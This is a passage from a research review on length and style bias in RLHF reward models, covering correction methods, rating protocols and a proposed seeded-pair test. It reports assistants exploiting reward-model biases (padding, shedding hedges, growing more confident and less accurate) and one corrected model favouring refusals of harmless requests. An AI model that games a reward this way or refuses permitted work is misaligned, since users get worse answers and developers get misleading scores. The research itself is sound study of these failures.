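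Crome ranked 85.5 percent of RewardBench pairs correctly with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that scores each answer separately. Conventional training achieved 79.1 percent, and RRM, an earlier method that also borrows answers from other questions, achieved 83.5 percent. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text from reWordBench, a test that adds meaningless strings and makes similar changes. Crome's training had not targeted any of those changes.

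Much of that second result reflects higher overall accuracy. The alterations reduced Crome's accuracy by 19.8 percent and RRM's by 21.5 percent, so Crome was only slightly less sensitive to them. Still, every version trained with ties did better than one trained only on the rewrites that changed quality. This supports the idea that some of a reward model's bias comes from a gap in the preference data rather than from a preference expressed in the labels.

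However, a model can satisfy the ties and still be biased toward length if it rewards length only in on-topic answers. The experiment also began with UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI, and did not compare the finished models with people, so the more robust scores are not necessarily closer to human ones.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, started from human labels and changed only how much each pair counts. Simple rules remove surface features from the winning answer, for instance by deleting bullet points, cutting repetition or replacing overconfident phrases. During training, the method checks how far these edits move the reward margin and whether they reverse the preference. Each pair then gets the weight

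$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where s is the average change in margin plus an extra amount for reversals. If removing bullet points lowers a margin from 1.5 to 1.0, without a reversal, s is 0.5 and the pair counts half as much as usual.

In the hard comparisons of the RM-Bench benchmark, the worse answer has the more attractive style. A conventionally trained model with 4 billion parameters got 41.3 percent of these right, and DynaCF raised this to 50.0 percent. For an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Accuracy on easy comparisons hardly changed. Since guessing would give 50 percent, the smaller model no longer systematically chose the more stylish answer, but it was no better than chance at picking the better one.

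The same human labels can thus produce models with different degrees of bias. The timing of the weights also mattered. When the researchers calculated them once, before training, the smaller model's hard score fell to 38.5 percent, below that of conventional training. They conclude that a pair's tendency to encourage a shortcut depends on what the model has already learned. A simpler explanation is that an untrained reward model's scores are close to random, so the weights discarded useful pairs. But weights calculated once after a short period of training also did slightly worse than conventional training, at 40.2 percent, which gives the researchers' interpretation some support.

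Training on the edited answers as additional pairs made the smaller model worse than using them only to set the weights. This does not necessarily conflict with the benefits of counterfactual retraining, because DynaCF's edits remove style from preferred answers, while Bharadwaj and colleagues added a bias to rejected ones.

### When removing one bias strengthens another

A reward model can do better on a benchmark and still train a worse assistant. Lamparth and colleagues showed this with a length penalty. They trained a small Llama assistant using the scores of Skywork-Llama-8B, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each version with four random seeds.

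| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy, without answer options | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

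The penalty shortened answers as intended without reducing multiple-choice accuracy. But on trivia questions, the assistant trained with the larger penalty was wrong more often and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty had neither effect, so the penalty was responsible.

Calling the assistant "overconfident" is correct but could mislead, because the gap between its confidence and accuracy widened mostly through lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The gap grew from 24 points to 43, and lower accuracy accounted for 15 of the additional 19 points. The size of that drop is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent. The result comes from one assistant, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

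Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the assistant used fewer words by dropping expressions of doubt, to which reward models tend to give lower scores anyway. They did not test this explanation directly, and it accounts for the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy.

Their general argument is that features which look unrelated on a benchmark may be related in an assistant's own answers. Imagine a reward that adds up an answer's length, confidence and true quality, all measured in standard deviations. A developer removes length from the sum and checks the new reward on benchmark answers in which the three features are unrelated. The correction looks perfect. In the assistant's answers, however, length has a correlation ρ with one of the other features. If the features follow a normal distribution, removing length changes the trained assistant's average for that other feature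 by

$$-\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

If β is 1 and length and quality correlate at 0.5 in the assistant's answers, the correction lowers quality by half a standard deviation. If the correlation is −0.5, the correction raises quality by the same amount. The benchmark gives the same result in both cases, because its answers have not changed. The formula would also explain the trivia experiment if the assistant's longer answers tended to contain more hedging. Length and confidence would then be negatively correlated, and removing the reward for length would raise confidence.

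Lamparth and colleagues use examples of this kind to prove that scores on a benchmark's fixed set of answers cannot, in general, distinguish a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality. This holds even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every answer, but it assumes that the benchmark's answers differ from the assistant's, as they usually do. The remedy is to train one assistant with the old reward and another with the new one, then compare their answers for quality and for other irrelevant features.

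They also retested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length across many questions and subtracts the trend. Over five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But an assistant learns by comparing answers to the same question, and within a question the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the within-question correlation went from +0.07 to −0.14, so the correction replaced a mild preference for long answers with a stronger preference for short ones.

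None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such side effects. Five reduced quality in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the retests. Twelve improved the assistant by some measure, but their studies did not track enough other features. Studies of the remaining 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on an assistant's quality. When Crome, one of the twelve, chose the best of several answers, it picked refusals of harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 points more often than the ordinary reward model did.

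The survey does not show that most corrections fail. Its standard is demanding because nobody can list every irrelevant feature an assistant might exploit, and a correction can be shown to work only for the features someone has measured. The survey does not cover DynaCF or the counterfactual retraining, but whether they would stop an assistant from exploiting irrelevant features is also unknown, because their developers tested reward models and did not train assistants with them.

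### Pretraining, machine labels and deliberate selection

A reward model begins as a language model and may be biased before it is trained on any labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Gemma and Llama, which differ in how much they favour agency (roughly, achievement and control) over communion (warmth and connection). Removing the difference took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A gap between Qwen and the other two remained after 100,000 pairs, and some models trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model still showed a gap after more than 630,000.

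WebGPT contains only 19,600 pairs, so pretraining could easily still influence a model trained on it. But these findings concern values, and a preference for length may be easier to change. On Stack, a reward model trained from Llama-7B had a strong length bias when the labels were unbalanced and almost none when they were balanced. Pretraining alone cannot explain that difference. It is a more plausible explanation for the bias that remained after balancing on RLCD, and for the Skywork models that favoured length although their training labels apparently did not.

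Machine-made labels are another possible source of length bias. Of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, the preference for long answers was strongest in RLCD, which was labelled automatically, and weakest in the one labelled by raters. The datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the labels, but RLCD shows that a strong link between length and winning can arise without raters, perhaps because a language model writes more when asked to be helpful.

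A language model that chooses between finished answers may have learned its preferences from human ratings, so a bias in its labels could come from people even if no person had seen the pairs. Researchers could compare human and model labels directly by training separate reward models, from the same starting point, on the choices that experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo made in MultiPref. Because all three judged the same answers, any consistent difference between the reward models would have to come from the labels.

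Developers can also introduce a bias by trying to remove one. Fein and colleagues suspect that this explains why newer reward models penalize verbose mathematics, and the effect of counterfactual retraining on lists shows that it can happen. Lamparth and colleagues cite a later attempt to balance WebGPT for length, in which the assistant's answers shrank from 198 tokens before training to 125 after it. A GPT-4o judge preferred that assistant in 25 percent of comparisons and its opponent in 45 percent. Such a model's bias against length comes from the developers' choice of which human judgments to keep, and the raters who made those judgments may not share it.

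## Ways of collecting ratings that might reduce the bias

Removing a bias from finished data can leave the opposite bias behind, so developers may do better to collect less biased ratings in the first place. But most trials of rating methods measured how often raters agreed with each other or with an earlier label, which is a poor guide to bias because raters who all pick the longer answer agree perfectly. Only psychologists have directly tested whether a method stops irrelevant material from changing people's judgments, and they used other tasks.

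| Method | Trials with raters of AI answers | Psychology experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about irrelevant material | Clearer instructions raised agreement | Mixed results |
| Training and test questions | Agreement rose, for several possible reasons | Experts seem to resist dilution better |
| Separate scores | No controlled comparison | Little direct evidence |
| Marking irrelevant passages first | Accuracy rose when software did the marking | Removing irrelevant facts ended dilution |
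| Written reasons | Common, but no controlled comparison | Accountability increased dilution |
| More time | Correlations only | Time limits made seductive details more harmful |
| Pairs of equal length | No controlled comparison | None |
| Single or side-by-side rating | No controlled comparison | Depends on the material |
| Search tools and AI help | Better reward models, effect on bias unknown | None |

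### Instructions

The cheapest method is to tell raters how to judge length. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors that a helpful answer does not ramble, but also that truthfulness and harmlessness usually matter more than helpfulness. A contractor following these rules should normally choose a rambling true answer over a brief false one.

The rating guidelines in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) were more detailed. Raters were to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones and give credit for detail related to the question, but extraneous information had to be minimal. If two answers were equally correct and informative, the shorter one was better. In one example, a user asks when the Hong Kong entertainer Andy Lau started working. The guidelines fault an answer that includes the year of his debut among other facts about him, because it does not answer the question directly. Under these rules,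 the plain egg answer beats the one with the ostrich but loses to one that adds the longer boiling time needed in the mountains.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) provides some evidence that the wording of raters' instructions matters. Its expert annotators judged answers from models that can read images. After pilot rounds, the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement about whether an answer was correct rose from 61 to 75 percent, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63 to 75 percent. The researchers did not measure length bias, and looking for omissions could increase it, since a longer answer usually leaves out less.

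It is unclear from psychology research whether telling raters to ignore padding would reduce the bias. In one experiment, warning participants that some information might be irrelevant removed dilution, but in Kemmelmeier's work, telling them to separate relevant from irrelevant facts did not.

### Training and test questions

Training with worked examples could show raters what counts as padding. The largest recorded improvement in agreement between raters comes from *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Agreement on helpfulness, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.465 to 0.706 as the researchers clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases. But they also hired extra raters for disputed answers, kept the three ratings that agreed best and removed raters who often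 disagreed with others, so much of the increase may come from discarding ratings that disagreed.

Agreement on verbosity rose too, but only from 0.342 to 0.536. Raters agreed less on whether an answer was wordy than on whether it was helpful, so a rule against wordiness would affect similar answers unevenly. The process also took a lot of work, since each answer needed 3.41 raters on average and about half of all the ratings did not end up in the final dataset.

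Rater training may not carry over to new subjects. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to judge sequences of actions by a particular rule. The participants did not follow the rule in a new domain, possibly because they were tired. A rater who learns to spot padding in recipes might likewise miss it in answers about tax law.

Developers can check what raters have learned by mixing in questions with known answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 raters chose the safer of two answers and earned a bonus if they got every test question right. The researchers used as test questions the two pairs on which a Skywork reward model was most confident (above 99.99 percent). Choosing test questions about padding this way would be risky, because Singhal and colleagues found that reward models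 were often confident and right when the longer answer had won. The bonus could then pay raters for sharing the model's bias, so people would need to write those test questions themselves.

### Separate scores

Raters may be less likely to let wordiness affect their overall score if they can record it separately. In *HelpSteer* (2023), the predecessor of HelpSteer2, raters scored each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Under its guidelines, a redundant restatement lowers the coherence score, which covers repetition, and needless jargon raises the complexity score. The irrelevant ostrich fact raises the verbosity score, but no scale measures relevance, so an off-topic answer could get the same verbosity score as one that is merely wordy.

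A reward model trained on these data predicts all five scores, and developers choose how to combine them:

$$R = w_1 s_{\text{helpful}} + w_2 s_{\text{correct}} + w_3 s_{\text{coherent}} + w_4 s_{\text{complex}} + w_5 s_{\text{verbose}}$$

Setting $w_5$ to zero removes the direct reward for verbosity, but any length bias already in raters' helpfulness scores remains.

That bias may have been small in HelpSteer2, where verbosity and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.26 in the original HelpSteer. Wang and colleagues conclude that wordiness influenced their raters less. Scoring each quality separately cannot explain the difference, because both datasets used the same five scales. But the newer answers were also three times as long on average, at 1,493 characters compared with 497. An extra sentence probably improves a short answer more than a long one, so the correlation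 could have fallen even if wordiness influenced the raters as much as before.

The scores may not be very separate either. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94. Perhaps the answers were helpful because they were accurate, but Chen and colleagues note older research showing that a general impression can influence ratings of specific qualities. A rater impressed by a long answer might then also score it higher for correctness.

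### Marking the irrelevant parts first

Kemmelmeier's participants stopped diluting their judgments only when they removed the irrelevant facts. The closest trial with AI answers is *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), whose rating screen partly does this for raters by showing less relevant claims in fainter grey. GPT-4 splits each answer into short claims, and another model estimates how relevant each claim is to the conversation. In the padded egg answer, the ostrich claim would appear fainter than the boiling time.

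The 160 participants judged five pairs on an ordinary screen and five on the new one. With the new screen, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 66.3 percent, and each choice took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who were not fully certain of their choices, accuracy rose by 6.4 points. In a smaller study of 36 people, ranking claims by relevance helped them focus on the main points.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original HH-RLHF labels, each of which came from a single annotator, according to de Langis and colleagues. The higher figure could therefore mean that raters matched those annotators' choices more often without choosing better answers. Shi and colleagues also excluded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, because people might favour the longer answer. This made their test fairer but removed the cases that would reveal a length bias.

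Raters could do the marking themselves by striking out every sentence the reader doesn't need, then choosing between what remains. This would follow Kemmelmeier's procedure more closely, but it takes longer. The ratings also wouldn't reflect the unnecessary sentences, which are a real defect because the user will receive the unedited answer, so developers would have to account for them separately. Shi and colleagues add that splitting answers into claims does not suit judgments of tone, style or coherence.

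### Written reasons and more time

Asking raters to explain their choices seems likely to make them more careful. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) required raters to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.89, but the researchers had kept only the three ratings that agreed best and dropped pairs with large disagreements, so we can't tell from this figure whether writing reasons helped.

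Asking raters to justify their ratings is the remedy that psychology gives the clearest reason to doubt. Tetlock and Boettger found that irrelevant facts had about twice as much effect on people who expected to justify themselves. Raters' reasons may also fail to reveal the bias. In the PRISM conversations, people's stated reasons matched the qualities they perceived in an answer more closely than they matched its measurable features. Someone can honestly write "more factual" about an answer that seemed factual because it was long. Asking raters to write why the rejected answer might be better is more promising. In one experiment, considering the opposite conclusion stopped irrelevant facts from diluting people's judgments, though that experiment did not involve AI answers.

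Giving raters more time might also help. González and colleagues cite a 2012 meta-analysis in which seductive details did more harm when readers had a time limit. Slower reading was linked to disagreement in de Langis and colleagues' data, but this doesn't count against giving raters more time, because difficult pairs could explain both and the difference in speed was small (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315).

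Developers who discard suspiciously fast ratings should allow for the length of the text. *ResponseRank* (2025) compares rating times only between pairs of similar length, because longer texts take longer to judge. A single cutoff for all pairs would mostly remove choices between short answers.

De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of answers, which raters often skip. The questions would catch careless reading but also make raters read padding they might otherwise miss, which could increase dilution. The researchers paid about 30 cents per choice, so doubling the time per choice at the same hourly pay would raise the price to about 60 cents.

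### Equal lengths and separate ratings

If both answers in a pair are the same length, length cannot influence the choice between them. Suppose the probability that a rater prefers answer A is σ(q + γz), where q is the difference in quality, z is the difference in length and γ is the weight the rater gives to length. When z is 0 in every pair, γ disappears from the formula, so every value of γ fits the labels equally well. A reward model therefore cannot learn from these labels either to favour length or to ignore it, and it could keep any preference about length left over from pretraining.

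A loose limit on the difference in length between paired answers could also keep the pairs in which raters favour the longer answer and discard those in which they favour the shorter one. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, human annotators tended to favour the longer answer when the gap was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large, though these tendencies were not strong and may not be typical. With a strict limit, developers must discard many pairs or generate answers to a fixed length, even for questions where a better answer needs more room.

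Raters can also judge answers separately, though psychology research has not settled which format is better. Comparing options side by side helped people choose between Hsee's sets of dinnerware, but it did not stop irrelevant brain science from influencing people's judgments.

Some developers combine single and paired scoring. Annotators in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) first score each answer alone for factual grounding, safety and format, then compare the answers for overall preference. Wang and colleagues had HelpSteer2 raters score two answers to the same prompt in sequence, and report that this made the scores better calibrated. Neither team tested whether the order of work changes how much padding affects ratings. *AIR* (2025) sets out a comparison of single and paired scoring, but for language models that label data rather than human raters.

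### Search engines and AI help

A rater who can check facts has less need to rely on length. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this properly when they built Skywork-Reward-V2. They had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. Each model's score is an average over several benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Reward model's score |
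|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for that pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a checking procedure | 74.2 |

Before the trial, models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 could be noise. The full procedure clearly helped, but it combined several tools, including a search engine that annotators had to use to check facts and an AI assistant that ran any code. The researchers measured general performance but did not test whether the models had become less sensitive to padding.

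Help from an AI system could introduce new biases. If the system favours lists or technical language, its comments may lead raters to favour them too. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), in which people judged whether AI agents had leaked private information, uses a sensible precaution. Raters recorded and explained a choice before they saw an AI-written comparison of the two answers, and they could then revise their choice. If developers keep both the first and final choices, they can see whether the AI help moved raters towards longer answers. Wang and colleagues were stricter in HelpSteer3-Preference, where they encouraged raters to search the web but banned them from using language models.

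Tools can also help people find errors without recommending an answer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people looking for the faulty step in a model's reasoning found it 66.1 percent of the time in ordinary text and 85.2 percent in an interactive diagram. But raters who are better at finding mistakes may still like padding in a correct answer.

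### A test with seeded pairs

Developers could measure the effect of these methods by hiding test pairs among the ordinary ones. Each test pair would contain an answer and a copy with one irrelevant sentence added, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did with LLM judges. The original answers should include both good and poor ones, and the added sentences should include restatements, off-topic facts and anecdotes. A separate group should first confirm that each addition is useless to the person asking, and Tetlock and Boettger's 80 percent threshold would be a reasonable standard.

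The developers then assign raters at random to two protocols. For example, one group might follow ordinary instructions while the other strikes out irrelevant sentences before judging. Both groups judge the same pairs, with the left and right positions shuffled. The developers calculate each group's skew rate for padding from these choices.

A small skew takes many judgments to detect. Suppose the true rate is 55 percent and the developers want an 80 percent chance of distinguishing it from 50 percent, using the usual 5 percent significance level. The number of independent judgments they need is

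$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}\right)^2}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 780$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Detecting a skew of 60 percent would take only about 190 judgments. Distinguishing a protocol that produces 55 percent from one that produces 50 percent takes about 1,565 judgments from each group, because both rates are then uncertain.

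These figures assume that every judgment is independent. If each rater judges m test pairs, and two judgments by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the number of judgments needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.05, 780 judgments become about 1,130. Having many raters judge the same few pairs causes a similar problem.

Raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. Ignoring ties, this is the consistency expected if people choose their real favourite 80 percent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, if the padded version were people's real favourite in 55 percent of cases, they would choose it only 53 percent of the time, and detecting that would take about 2,180 judgments. The estimate is rough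 because it rests on only ten people.

Last, the developers train reward models on the two groups' labels for the ordinary pairs, leaving out the test pairs so that the models cannot learn them directly. They then use the models to score the test pairs and calculate how much padding raises each model's scores. Noisier labels tend to shrink all of a model's margins, so the developers should divide this increase by the model's typical margin between a good and a bad answer.

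Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, provide a suitable statistical test. They designed it to compare one model's confidence before and after a change to the text, but it would also work for two models scoring the same pairs. If d is the difference between the models on each of N pairs, then

$$\text{effect size} = \frac{\text{mean}(d)}{\text{sd}(d)} \qquad\qquad t = \text{effect size} \times \sqrt{N}$$

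If the average difference across 400 pairs is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 1, the effect size is 0.15 and t is 3. Zang and colleagues count a difference only if it is statistically significant and larger than a limit chosen in advance, because with enough pairs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Two models trained on identical labels can differ by chance, so the developers should also train several models per protocol and check that models from different protocols differ more than models from the same protocol.

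### Punishing useful detail

A skew rate of 50 percent is not always the right target. Under the PKU-SafeRLHF rules, a careful rater would reject every padded copy and have a skew rate of zero. But raters who always chose the shorter answer would also have a skew rate of zero, and they would reject the cooking advice for people in the mountains too. Raters told to penalize length might overcorrect this way, as readers did in one of Oppenheimer's experiments.

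The test therefore needs a second kind of pair, in which the added sentence is useful. The table shows invented results for three protocols. The last column is the log-odds of choosing the longer answer when the added sentence is useful, minus the log-odds when it is useless. If a reward model learned each group's preferences exactly, this would be how much more reward it adds for useful detail than for padding.

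| Invented protocol | Chose longer answer, useless addition | Chose longer answer, useful addition | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about length | 55% | 80% | 1.19 |
| "Mark down long answers" | 30% | 55% | 1.05 |
| Strike out irrelevant sentences first | 35% | 80% | 2.01 |

The second protocol's raters are slightly worse than the uninstructed ones at telling useful detail from padding. They are harsher towards both, which makes the protocol look best if only padding is measured. A reward model trained on their choices would teach an assistant to leave out useful detail as well as padding.

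### When a bias may be a preference

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that preference tasks usually have no true label, because raters may legitimately want different things. Some people like anecdotes, and many like a warm tone. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which presents a method for removing length bias, acknowledges that human preferences may not be independent of length, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for longer answers.

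Whether raters are wrong to favor anecdotes depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In one, raters apply the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. If those standards exclude anecdotes, choosing one is a mistake that the developers can overrule.

In another role, raters provide evidence. A rater's enjoyment of the story about the uncle is relevant evidence if the question is what the public enjoys, but not if it is which answer leaves a cook better informed. Raters can also have authority to decide how an assistant should behave, provided that they represent the population and the developers have agreed to this. If developers then corrected for these raters' liking of anecdotes, they would defeat the purpose of asking them.

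Coyne recommends splitting the task and choosing what role the raters play in each part. For example, knowledgeable raters could judge whether a boiling time in the answer is correct, while a representative sample decides how friendly the answer should sound. Being able to match raters to each part is a better argument for separate scores than their effect on length bias, which is uncertain.

It is harder to tell whether a choice expresses a real preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for choices that stay the same over time, survive a rewording of the question and predict what people do. For 18.6 percent of prompts in their data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

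Consistency is weaker evidence of a real preference than it seems, because people can make the same mistake repeatedly. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people reward length, which could reflect either their tastes or habitual shortcuts. A more direct test would be to highlight the added sentence and ask raters whether they still want it. Someone who enjoyed an anecdote would probably keep it, while someone who thought a restatement added information would have no reason to.

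Even a real preference for padding does not justify giving it to everyone. Training can turn a slight majority preference into an assistant that pads nearly every answer. Past ratings are a poor basis for adapting answers to each user instead. In PRISM, information about individual users improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. Asking users how long they want answers may work better, since such requests matched how people rated length.
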